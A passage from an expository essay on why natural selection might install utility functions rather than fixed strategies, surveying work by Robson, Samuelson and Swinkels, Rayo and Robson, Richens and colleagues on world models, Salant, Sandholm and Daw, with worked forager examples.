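An entirely new food raises the same problem. Vromen discusses a later argument of Robson's, in which a new bundle of goods becomes available and natural selection has to attach a utility to it. That could happen only if the bundle mattered to survival for a long time, by which point it would no longer be new. Vromen asks what individuals were supposed to do in the meantime. An animal that valued sweetness could apply its existing utility function to an unfamiliar sweet fruit, but the function would mislead the animal if the fruit were poisonous.

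The bandit rule is also useful only if the distributions change at a certain pace. Once the agent has settled on an arm, it never tries the other again, so it won't notice if the other becomes better. The distributions can be new to each generation, but they have to last for most of an individual's life. If they lasted for thousands of generations, selection could build in the choice of arm, and the agent wouldn't need to experiment.

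### Specialised mechanisms

Robson (2002), in *Evolution and Human Nature*, proposes that nature might impose preferences over consumption but let local knowledge shape beliefs and leave the final choice flexible. Vromen's main objection is that Robson compares these agents only with automata whose genes dictate their choices, and leaves out a third kind of agent. Vromen adds that Robson gives no evidence that the two kinds he compares ever competed.

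Evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides and Tooby, and Gigerenzer's group, which studies simple rules of thumb, suggest something between a utility function and a full strategy. They think people have many evolved mechanisms, each guiding learning and choice for one kind of problem, such as finding food, choosing a mate or avoiding predators. A mechanism responds only to the right kind of input, and it can prescribe different actions in different circumstances. A collection of such mechanisms can therefore produce flexible behaviour without a general ability to compare options. Each mechanism is part of a strategy, with a response that selection has shaped for a recurring type of situation.

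Vromen's example comes from experiments on reasoning. People often fail to infer from "if P, then Q" and "not Q" that P is false, but they do considerably better when the task is to catch someone cheating on a social contract. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the improvement to a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. They argue more generally that when two problems have different best solutions, two specialised procedures will solve them more efficiently than one general procedure. Vromen adds that specialised mechanisms may also reduce the need for deliberation.

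The best reply is that a specialised mechanism works well in conditions like those in which it evolved, but can fail in unprecedented ones. Vromen concedes much of this. He accepts that a general device might be worth the extra resources it needs if novelty were massive, although he reports the evolutionary psychologists' view that humans never evolved one. He thinks part of the disagreement is about which problems shaped human behaviour, which is an empirical question. Robson's models don't settle this because they assume novelty, and the reasoning experiments don't measure how often our ancestors faced situations for which they had no suitable mechanism.

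The two positions are also closer than they look. Robson's bandit rule is a narrow procedure that adds up utilities and compares two totals. An animal could use this rule in a specialised mechanism for choosing among feeding sites, and that mechanism would contain a utility function. Evidence of specialised mechanisms therefore counts more against a single, general optimiser than against the selection of utilities.

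Vromen also doubts that our distant ancestors could have followed the rule, since keeping a running total over a long period takes a good memory. An experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in 1978, which Robson describes in his survey, weakens this objection. They gave great tits (small songbirds) a choice between two options with unknown probabilities of success. The birds gave up some food early on to learn about the options, and came within 5% of the theoretical maximum payoff. They did this without human powers of memory, though we can't tell from the result whether they kept totals of utility or used some other rule.

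Vromen's complaint that Robson gives the two kinds of agent different abilities is harder to answer. The agent with a utility function can also remember, compare and learn, while its rival can do none of these. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why sophisticated cognition is useful rather than why utility functions evolved. Robson thinks utility came first, because the brain's reward centres are older than the expanded frontal lobes that humans use for reasoning.

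To separate the two, Vromen proposes an agent with the same utility function but no memory beyond the latest try. It stays with an arm if the last try was satisfying enough, and otherwise switches. When the arms bring a meal on 60% and 40% of tries, this agent spends 60% of its time on the better arm and gets a meal on 52% of tries. Choosing at random would give it 50%, and Robson's rule close to 60%. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from the agent's ability to remember and compare past tries. The selector has to provide that ability along with the utility function.

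## What must an agent know before it can act on preferences?

To act on its preferences, an agent needs a causal model that represents the actions open to it, what each could lead to, and how likely each result is. Suppose a forager values a meal of fish at 3 and a meal of berries at 2. It has assigned values to meals, but it has to choose between actions. Without a causal model, it has no reason to walk to the lake.

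Suppose fish are scarce everywhere this morning and berries are plentiful only by the river. The table shows what the animal does if one part of its causal model is missing. The last column gives its average expected utility over all sixteen possible mornings, assuming they are equally common.

| Missing part | What the animal does this morning | Expected utility this morning | Average over all mornings |
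|---|---|---|---|
| None | Picks berries by the river | 1.80 | 2.42 |
| The option of picking berries by the river | Fishes | 0.90 | 2.36 |
| Which action leads to which food | Chooses at random | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| How likely each search is to succeed | Fishes at either place | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Overlooking one option does little harm on average, because that option is rarely the only good one. But an animal that doesn't know which action leads to which food does no better than one with no utility function.

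The model also has to be causal. Gulls gather where fish are plentiful, so an animal can use gulls as a sign of fish. But if a storm has driven the gulls away, their absence is not evidence about the fish. To understand this, the animal must know that fish attract gulls and that gulls don't bring fish. An animal with a sixteen-row table of responses doesn't need a causal model, since it only has to recognise which morning it is.

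### Tastes in place of knowledge

A selector that sets only a utility function therefore relies on the agent to have or learn a causal model. Samuelson and Swinkels consider the difficulty of providing this model the most important constraint on evolution. Mutation and selection can easily strengthen a sexual urge or create a preference for mates with symmetrical features. It is far harder to produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, that this chance varies with the mate's age and health, and that asymmetry can come from genetic damage that offspring may inherit.

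A taste can summarise a long causal chain without including its steps, whereas knowledge of the chain would have to include them. If some animals like carrots a little more than others do, selection favours the ones whose degree of liking leads to the most descendants, however complicated the causal route.

Samuelson and Swinkels's accept-or-reject model shows how a taste can help an agent whose knowledge is faulty. In the model, an animal eats whenever *y* + δ > 0, where *y* is its taste for eating and δ is its estimate of how much eating improves its chance of survival. Its chance of survival is *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. Both vary between occasions, and the animal estimates each from a separate signal.

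The crucial assumption is that the animal must interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is accurate and the other is worthless, because it lacks the background knowledge to tell which to trust. Without this restriction, selection would only have to make the animal value survival and update its beliefs correctly.

Their Proposition 1 states that the best value of *y* satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0.

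The animal is undecided when δ = −*y*. If eating would then help on average, a slightly stronger taste for food would improve its chances, and if eating would hurt, a slightly weaker taste would. So at the best *y*, eating and not eating give an undecided animal equal chances on average. This means *y* = 0 is best only if an animal that estimates the two chances as equal is right on average. Such an animal can eat because it understands what food does, without liking food.

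In the second example, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the animal observes it exactly. Rejecting the food always gives a 1/3 chance of survival, but the animal's signal about that chance is random noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The animal treats both signals as accurate.

Without a taste for food, the animal eats whenever *p* is higher than the noise, which happens with probability *p*. Its chance of survival on such an occasion is *p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × 1/3, and the average of this over all values of *p* is

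1/3 + 1/6 = 0.500.

With a taste of *y*, the animal is undecided when the noise equals *p* + *y*. This can happen only if *p* is between 0 and 1 − *y*, and every value in that range is equally likely, so *p* then averages (1 − *y*)/2. Setting this equal to the true value of rejecting, 1/3, gives *y* = 1/3.

The animal now eats with probability *p* + *y*, or with certainty once *p* + *y* exceeds 1. Averaging over *p* again gives a survival rate, for any *y* from 0 to 1, of

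1/2 + *y*(1 − *y*)²/6.

At *y* = 1/3 the survival rate is 85/162, or about 0.525, the highest that any taste can give. An animal with perfect information would eat exactly when *p* is above 1/3 and would survive with probability 5/9, or about 0.556. The taste therefore recovers four ninths of the survival probability that the animal loses through ignorance.

In this example, an animal that follows the signals without a taste for food survives half the time, the same as one that always eats. The animal's information becomes useful only when selection adds the taste.

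The example also exposes a weakness in the argument. The animal lacks a single fact, that rejecting succeeds a third of the time, and the taste that makes up for it is also a single number. If selection could set that belief as easily as it sets *y*, it could get 0.556 instead of 0.525. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine many such situations, each with its own value of rejecting, and allow selection to tailor utilities, but not the rule for forming beliefs, to each one. They justify this difference with the informal argument about long causal chains. That argument is convincing for nutrition, but an inborn expectation about one common danger might be no harder to select than a taste.

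### Correcting the close decisions

Proposition 1 implies that the best utility for an act doesn't reflect the act's average value, or even the agent's average error about it. Suppose that when the animal estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its estimates are usually around 0.6, the true advantage is usually around 0.4, so the animal tends to overrate food. But when it thinks that eating makes no difference, the true advantage averages 0.1. The best taste is *y* = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes the animal eat more even though it already tends to overrate food.

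If the animal's estimates are less informative, the taste should be stronger. With a true advantage of 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best *y* is 1, which is enough to override almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking. A person is unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

A single taste also can't correct errors of different sizes. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular hunt well, while his belief that food will stay plentiful is a poor guide to whether he should eat a steak in front of him. In one example, rejecting always succeeds half the time, but the agent's signal about this is again noise. The chance of success from accepting is spread evenly between 3/8 and 3/4 for a steak at hand, and between 1/8 and 1 for a hunt. The averages are equal, but the best utility advantage for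 accepting is 3/8 for the steak and only 1/8 for the hunt. Selection can produce both by giving eating steak a utility of 1/8 and leaving an available steak uneaten a utility of −1/4. The agent then suffers from a temptation it wouldn't have felt if the steak had been out of sight.

Tastes can replace knowledge, but the selector may need more of them if the agent's errors vary more between settings. Needing more tastes reduces the advantage of selecting a utility function instead of a full strategy.

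How much the selector has to supply also depends on what the agent can safely learn. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snake bite with a poisonous mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but the agent will almost always survive the first mushroom and learn to stop. An agent that crosses the swamp every day for a year gets no warning and has about a 31% chance of dying. Selection should therefore produce a stronger fear of snakes than of mushrooms, and the fear of snakes should persist even when the agent believes the swamp is safe.

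Selection can also make some things easier to learn. Rayo and Robson cite experiments by Cook and Mineka on monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys readily learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey act afraid, but it was much harder to teach them to fear flowers.

### Why utility attaches to food and sex

The same model explains why people want things other than descendants. If an agent fully understood how its actions affected its number of descendants, a utility function for descendants alone would do better than one that also rewarded eating and sex. Knowledge and tastes can replace each other at any step. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an agent that likes sex, and knows what leads to it, does not need a separate taste for courtship.

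An agent that cared only about offspring would do badly if it tried to learn what produces them by counting, as Robson and Robalino show with a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, so it averages 5/3. Option B has the probabilities reversed and averages 4/3. The agent tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and chooses at random if they produced the same number.

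The probability that A produces two and B produces one is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the agent then chooses A. The results are equal with probability 4/9, and the agent then chooses A half the time. It therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and to B, the worse option, with probability 1/3.

After committing, such agents average 14/9 offspring, compared with 5/3 for agents born with a preference for A. This disadvantage of about 7% per generation would halve their numbers relative to the others in ten generations. More trials improve the agent's choice only slowly. If it tried each option three times, it would still choose wrongly 21% of the time, and the trials would produce nine offspring on average, whereas Robson and Robalino note that a couple in a stable population has only two.

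The example doesn't favour preferences over strategies, because a built-in rule to choose A would do just as well as a built-in preference for A.

Preferences can also add ancestral evidence to the agent's own, as the dislike of crocodiles did. In Rayo and Robson's model, the right weight for each kind of evidence depends on how precise it is. For example, suppose an animal stores food for a winter of unknown length, and its fitness falls with the square of the gap between the weeks of food it stores, *x*, and the weeks the winter lasts. Ancestral experience points to 20 weeks, this autumn's weather points to 12, and the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best amount to store is then

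0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 18 weeks.

An animal that wanted only fitness and knew only the weather would store 12 weeks of food. But suppose its utility is

fitness − 3(*x* − 20)².

It now likes stores of around 20 weeks, and its expected utility is highest at 18. If the next year's weather points to 24 weeks, the same utility function leads it to store 21, which is again the best amount.

Rayo and Robson prove that adding a term like this to fitness produces the best action more generally, under conditions that make that action increase with each piece of evidence. The more precise nature's evidence is relative to the agent's, the more the term outweighs the agent's judgment. They suggest that this is why a hiker in the Arctic worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall. There are few good reasons to approach a bear but many to cross a river,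 and the hiker can judge the crossing better than nature can.

In Rayo and Robson's model the selector recovers the whole loss, whereas in Samuelson and Swinkels's example it recovered less than half. But Rayo and Robson's agent has to know more for this to work. The animal storing food has to know how its stores and the length of the winter together affect its fitness, and draw correct conclusions from the weather. Its utility function makes up for missing evidence about the winter, but not for a missing causal model.

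### Robust strategies contain causal models

A selector can sometimes avoid the problem by setting the strategy directly. An animal can blink, for example, without knowing how eyes work. But two theorems about artificial agents show that this stops working if the strategy has to succeed under enough different conditions.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility. The environment can then shift, meaning something from outside changes a variable, for instance by fixing its value. The agent knows which shift happened but can't practise under the new conditions.

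The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables its utility depends on, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk, and that the best decision depends on the environment. Richens and Everitt then prove that anyone who knew the optimal decisions under all such shifts, including random mixtures of them, could reconstruct the network. The reconstruction includes every variable that affects the agent's utility directly or indirectly, with all the arrows and probabilities. It works for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced ones where changing some variable leaves expected utility exactly the same.

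Decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an animal can eat roots, for a guaranteed utility of 0.6, or go to the lake, for a utility of 1 if there are fish and 0 if there are none. It learns that something has emptied the lake with probability *r*. If the usual chance of fish is *P*, the lake is now worth (1 − *r*)*P*. If the animal switches to roots once *r* passes 0.25, an observer can infer that *P* = 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition for the rest of the argument by working backwards from utility. To cope with every disturbance, the agent must take account of whatever directly affects its utility, then whatever affects those things, and so on through all the earlier causes.

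Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected utility falls short of the optimum by no more than a fixed amount under every shift. An observer can then recover an approximate causal model. For small shortfalls, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, they show that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for every shift, and for any other utility function over the same variables.

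The theorem requires an agent to cope with shifts in every relevant variable, which no animal does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to reveal a less complete model, but they don't prove this. They also expect the theorem to extend to decisions that change the environment.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; conference version titled *General agents need world models*) covers decisions of that kind. The environment stays the same and the goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and a world model is an estimate of those probabilities. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent is competent if, for every such goal, its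 chance of success is at least 1 − *f* times the best possible chance, where *f* is its failure rate.

Their theorem states that the agent's policy determines an estimate of each probability *P* with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *f*))).

For *P* = 0.5, a failure rate of 10% and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.075. The bound is the same for an agent with a failure rate of 90% if its goals have 901 steps. Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

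The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose an agent will cast a fishing line ten times and can aim for either "at most *r* catches" or "more than *r* catches". An optimal agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 but "at most *r*" when *r* is 7, its chance of a catch on each cast must be between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred casts, the range is only about 0.01 wide.

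Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The original theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partially observed ones. The theorem shows that the policy contains the same information as a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A very large table of responses could contain the same information.

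The model also doesn't have to be fully causal. An animal pursuing many goals in a stable environment has to predict how fish and gulls will change after each of its actions, but it doesn't need to know whether fish attract gulls or gulls attract fish. It does need to know this to cope with a storm that removes the gulls. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

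### When a strategy needs no model

The theorems therefore rule out one way of making strategies easier to select. If an agent must perform well under a great many shifts, a selector can't avoid the need for causal knowledge by setting the agent's responses one by one, because responses that are good enough contain that knowledge. The knowledge must have come from the selector or from what the agent learned, and Samuelson and Swinkels's reasons for thinking that selection can't easily install it apply to responses as well as to beliefs.

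The 2024 theorem is more relevant to natural selection because it keeps the agent's utility fixed and varies the world. The 2025 theorem requires an agent that can take on many different goals, which is more like a machine that follows instructions than a forager.

Neither result applies to strategies for narrow conditions. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals all concern the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, without knowing whether that action succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten. Similarly, the forager with its sixteen-row table makes one choice each morning, and its table contains little information about its chances of catching anything. A strategy also needs little causal knowledge if the same few situations keep recurring. An optimiser with a poor causal model may do worse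 than a table under these conditions.

A taste that makes up for missing knowledge can mislead when conditions change, like the forager's taste for fish after the parasite. In Samuelson and Swinkels's second example, suppose the chance of surviving without the food rises from 1/3 to 2/3. An animal with no taste for food now survives two thirds of the time. An animal with the taste that used to be best, *y* = 1/3, survives only about 60% of the time, because it keeps eating when it shouldn't. An animal that knew the new chance would survive about 72% of the time.

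## How does an agent get from preferences to an action?

An agent with preferences and an accurate causal model still has to list its options, predict the possible results of each, weight the value of each result by its probability, compare the totals and act. For a forager choosing among four searches, this takes a few multiplications. The calculation grows quickly when one choice leads to another, or when other agents are choosing too.

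### A decision in two steps

Suppose the forager can't see the food from its den. It first walks to the lake or the river, sees whether fish are plentiful there, and then decides what to look for. Fish are plentiful at the lake on 40% of mornings and at the river on 60%. Berries are always plentiful at the lake and always scarce at the river. As before, a search for fish is worth 2.7 where they are plentiful and 0.9 where they are scarce, and a search for berries is worth 1.8 or 0.6.

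The animal has to start with the second choice. At the lake, it would fish if fish were plentiful and otherwise pick berries, so going there is worth

0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 2.16.

At the river, it would fish in either case, so going there is worth

0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.98.

The animal should therefore go to the lake. An animal that chose a food before leaving would go to the river, because fishing there is worth 1.98, while at the lake berries are worth 1.80 and fishing 1.62. The lake is better only because the animal can wait until it arrives to decide what to look for, so it has to predict its own later choice to recognize that the lake is better.

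A plan for this decision specifies where to go and what to do after each of the two things the animal could find there, so there are 2 × 2² = 8 plans. If every step offers two actions, with one of two observations between each step and the next, there are 2^(2ᵀ − 1) plans for *T* steps. An agent that works backwards from the last step doesn't have to compare whole plans. It makes one comparison at each point where it might have to choose:

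| Steps | Plans | Comparisons when working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 128 | 21 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 85 |
| 5 | about 2.1 billion | 341 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 349,525 |

Working backwards takes far fewer comparisons, but the number still roughly quadruples with each additional step. The number grows much more slowly if different histories lead to the same situation. If the forager only needed to consider where it was and whether fish were plentiful there, it would face four possible situations at every step after the first, and ten steps would take 37 comparisons. This shortcut fails if, for example, the berries it ate earlier don't grow back, because its best action then also depends on its past meals.

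An agent with a table of responses avoids this work when it acts.

### Remembering the best option so far

An agent that meets its options one at a time needs memory to compare them. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, models this with an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The automaton reads a list of alternatives in order. After each one, it either stops and chooses or moves to a state that depends on its current state and what it has just read. Its state is its only record of earlier alternatives. Salant measures the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

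Suppose a forager prefers fish to berries, berries to snails and snails to roots. It needs three states to choose the best food from every list. It can stop as soon as it sees fish, so fish need no state. It needs one state to record that berries are the best food so far and another to record that snails are. If it were in the same state after berries as after snails, and the list then ended with roots, it couldn't tell which food to go back for. After roots it can stay in its initial state, because any other food will replace them. In general, choosing the best of *n* possible alternatives takes *n* − 1 states.

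A satisficer needs only one state. It takes the first alternative it considers satisfactory, or the last one on the list if none is. If the four foods have utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and appear in random order, a forager that accepts either of the two best, fish and berries, gets 2.5 on average. A maximiser gets 3, and an agent that chooses at random averages 1.5.

The satisficer's choice depends on the order of the list. Salant proves that the same is true of every rule with fewer states than maximisation, even for some list of just two alternatives. He also proves that any rule that ignores order but doesn't follow a ranking, such as taking the second-best alternative, needs more states than maximisation. With ten alternatives, the second-best rule needs 55 states by Salant's method of counting, compared with nine for maximisation, because the agent has to keep track of the two best items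 so far. The same number of examples is enough to learn either rule, so a rule that is easy to learn can still need many states to run.

Salant finds that the best rule for an agent limited to a few states is a form of satisficing whose standard changes with what the agent has already seen. Such an agent tends to favour alternatives near the start of the list, though moving an alternative to the end can also make the agent choose it. People may behave similarly. American Airlines found in 1981 that travel agents booked the first flight on their screens 53% of the time.

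That figure could have other explanations, such as haste. *Complexity and Procedural Choice* is a more direct test, using simple bandit problems. Most participants used rules with fewer states than the best rule, which often reduced their rewards. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best rule. So they had been able to follow it, but had avoided the effort of remembering.

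Maximisation still needs little memory, since four bits can record which of nine states an agent is in. Salant's measure leaves out other work, such as finding the next alternative or predicting its consequences.

### When other agents are choosing too

In a game, the agent also has to predict what the other players will do. This is easy if it can observe how they usually behave. A forager who knows that 70% of the others go to the lake can use that figure just as it uses the chance of finding fish. An agent that knows only what the others want has to work out what they will choose, which depends on what they expect it to choose. A Nash equilibrium resolves this circularity because each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

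Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players can randomize among their actions, but his proof doesn't give an efficient way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves that this problem is PPAD-complete for three-player games, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. Some three-player games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, so the three-player result concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player uses an action that is worse than another by more than a small amount.

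PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, arrows connect the points of a network, with at most one arrow into each point and one out. The searcher starts at a point with an arrow out but none in, and has to find another point where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the path from the starting point can't loop back on itself and has to stop somewhere. But a short program can describe a network with 2ⁿ points by giving the neighbours of any point on request, so following the path could take exponentially many steps.

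A problem is complete for PPAD if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The theorem shows that a fast general method for finding equilibria would also solve other problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades. It doesn't prove that equilibria are hard to find, because nobody has proved that any problem in PPAD is hard. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) explains that the class includes finding market equilibria and dividing a cake so that nobody is envious.

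The result also concerns the worst case. Two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss can be solved quickly, and an older algorithm for other two-player games appears to be efficient in practice. The forager's small games are easy to solve. With many players, even listing the payoffs can be impractical, since a game with twenty players and two actions each needs a table of about 21 million payoffs.

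Daskalakis and colleagues doubt that groups of people can find equilibria that computers can't: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." The same reasoning applies to selection among strategies. If natural selection always brought strategies to an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating it. The difficulty of finding equilibria therefore counts against any claim that agents will reach one in complicated games, whether the selector sets their preferences or their strategies. It is a greater problem for optimisers only when they have to work out one another's choices from preferences, without seeing how the others behave.

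### Several equilibria for the same preferences

An agent that can find equilibria may find more than one. Suppose foragers hunt in pairs, and each goes to the lake or the river without knowing where its partner will go. Each gets 3 units of fitness if both go to the lake, 2 if both go to the river, and nothing if they go to different places. Even if every forager wants only fitness, all going to the lake is one equilibrium and all going to the river is another. The same utility function can therefore lead to a fitness of 3 in one population and 2 in another.

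Any theory of how selection acts on preferences has a problem when there are several equilibria. *Dynamically Stable Preferences* (Norman, 2004) observes that there is then no well-defined function from preferences to fitness, so the theory can't determine which preferences will spread.

Learning by trial and error doesn't remove the problem. Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, model pairs of agents that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent inherits a utility for each of the four outcomes and becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring positive utility. A pair can settle permanently on an outcome only if both agents find it rewarding. If both like mutual cooperation and mutual defection but dislike the other two outcomes, they could therefore settle on either of the two they like. Dridi and Akçay report that the mathematical theory they use gives almost no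 information about which of several stable outcomes a pair will reach, although the probabilities of reaching each one affect which utilities can be evolutionarily stable.

### Fast behaviour and slow preferences

One solution is to track how the population's behaviour changes over time. Sandholm's (2001) *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* models a large population in which each player chooses between two actions. A player's utility is the fitness from an action plus a personal bias for or against it. Players quickly adjust their behaviour until none of them wants to switch, while selection slowly changes how common each bias is. Players need to know how many others choose each action, but not what anyone else wants.

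The foragers illustrate this, with a few groups in place of Sandholm's continuous range of biases. If a share *x* of the population goes to the lake, foragers there get an average fitness of 3*x*, and those at the river get 2(1 − *x*). Half the foragers have no bias. The others get extra utility from being at the river: 1 unit for 20% of the population, 1.5 for another 20% and 4 for the remaining 10%. A forager with extra utility *b* prefers the lake once *x* exceeds (2 + *b*)/5, which is 0.4 for foragers with no bias, 0.6 when *b* is 1 and 0.7 when *b* is 1.5. Foragers with the strongest bias always prefer the river.

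These preferences support three stable patterns of behaviour:

| Share at the lake | Who goes to the lake | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nobody | 2.00 |
| 50% | Foragers with no bias | 1.25 |
| 90% | Everyone except those with the strongest bias | 2.45 |

Suppose the population starts with half its members at the lake. Going to the lake gives a fitness of 1.5 and going to the river gives 1, so foragers with no bias slowly become more common. At first, nobody changes their behaviour. But when the share at the lake reaches 60%, foragers with the weakest bias switch to the lake. They are now 16% of the population, so the share rises to 76%, which is enough for the next group to switch. The share at the lake jumps from 60% to 92%, although preferences have hardly changed. Selection then gradually removes the foragers who still go to the river.

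If everyone had started at the river, everyone would have stayed there. Sandholm shows more generally that in coordination games, where an action becomes relatively more attractive as more players choose it, the starting point determines which action everyone eventually takes. The only exception is a population that starts exactly where both actions are equally fit, which never moves.

Sandholm also compares the speed of change with what it would be if selection acted directly on strategies. At any given pattern of behaviour,

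speed under preference selection = speed under strategy selection ÷ (1 − *Df*).

Here *D* is the rate at which an action's relative fitness rises as more players choose it, and *f* is the density of players about to switch. In the foragers' game, *D* = 5. If a tenth of the population is spread evenly over a range of biases one unit wide around the point of indifference, *f* is 0.1 and behaviour changes twice as fast as under strategy selection. As *f* approaches 0.2, the speed grows without limit and behaviour jumps.

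If the lake becomes less attractive as it gets more crowded, *D* is negative. With *D* = −5 and *f* = 0.1, behaviour changes at two thirds of the speed, because some players leave the lake as others arrive. Such games have a single equilibrium for any mix of biases, and behaviour moves smoothly towards the point where both actions are equally fit.

Sandholm's model therefore determines behaviour and fitness from preferences, but only with information about the past. It also assumes that players find an equilibrium quickly, which is reasonable with two actions but less so in games where even computers struggle to find one. Norman instead selects an equilibrium by giving players slightly inaccurate signals of their own and their opponent's biases. When the signals are accurate enough, only one equilibrium remains. If neither forager has a bias, both go to the lake, because that is the better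 choice against a partner who is equally likely to go to either place.

### Planned actions and habits

Rats can both plan an action and repeat one from habit. In an outcome-devaluation experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, by letting the rats eat their fill of them or by pairing them with illness. They then give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, because a rat that received the food could learn from the bad experience to stop pressing. Without the food, a rat can respond to the pellet's lower value only by connecting the lever with the pellet and the pellet with its new value.

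Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a second test, in which pressing the lever no longer produces the food. A rat that presses because it expects food should respond to either change. If training has only strengthened the pressing itself, neither change should immediately affect it.

Rats press much less for a devalued pellet after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to the evidence reviewed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). Practice can therefore turn an action that depends on preferences into one that doesn't, at least for a while. However, rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Going to the tray, the last action before the food, also seems to remain sensitive, although the evidence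 is weaker.

Brain damage can disable one kind of control and leave the other working. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after training that would normally produce a habit. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignore devaluation even after moderate training. Each system can take over when the other fails, so a habit isn't just a plan carried out faster.

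Daw and colleagues model planning as a search through a tree of possible consequences, like the forager's calculation at the lake. The habit system instead stores one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. This makes choosing easy, but the number doesn't record which reward the rat expects.

For example, suppose a rat presses a lever and then goes to a tray for food with a value of 1. After each step, the habit system moves the stored value of that action halfway towards the value of what comes next. On the first trial, the value of going to the tray rises from 0 to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever stays at 0 because the tray had no value when the rat pressed. After three trials, the tray has a value of 0.875 and the lever 0.5. A planner that had learned what each action leads to could value both at 1 after the first trial.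 If the food then became worthless, the planner would value both at 0, while the stored values would stay the same until the rat tried the actions again.

In the model, an action is controlled by whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of its value. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so its estimates are less uncertain early on. But each step of the search adds some error, whereas recalling a stored value doesn't. After long training, the habit system therefore has the less uncertain estimate for the lever, which is two steps from the food. Planning keeps its advantage for the tray, which is one step away, and in the task with two actions, where the rat has less experience of each. Simulations reproduced this pattern, but Daw and colleagues didn't try to match the rats' exact rates of pressing.

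Stored values also make it harder to separate selecting preferences from selecting strategies. Natural selection can set what a rat finds rewarding, and experience can then turn those rewards into quick responses. The rat ends up with something like a table of responses to familiar situations, though natural selection never specified the entries.

Later research has revised the idea that two separate systems compete. In newer models the systems can cooperate, and in some the agent also weighs the time that planning takes against the better choices it might bring. That time may explain why stress makes both rats and people rely more on habit. Daw and colleagues had already suggested one form of cooperation, in which an agent searches a few steps ahead and uses stored values for whatever lies beyond. In the ten-step problem, an agent that looked three steps ahead would make 21 comparisons instead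 of 349,525. It would notice that a food had lost its value only if the meal were within those three steps.

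## Is it better to learn other agents' preferences or a response to each game?

A habit helps only in a situation the agent has met before. When other agents are involved, many situations are new, because even a small set of outcomes can form a huge number of games. An agent can learn a separate response to each game, or it can learn what the other players want and use that to predict what they will do in games it has never played.

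*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) models competition between these two ways of learning. The model extends Robson's argument that a utility function helps an agent choose between unfamiliar gambles. In this case, the agent faces unfamiliar games and lacks information about the other players' preferences.

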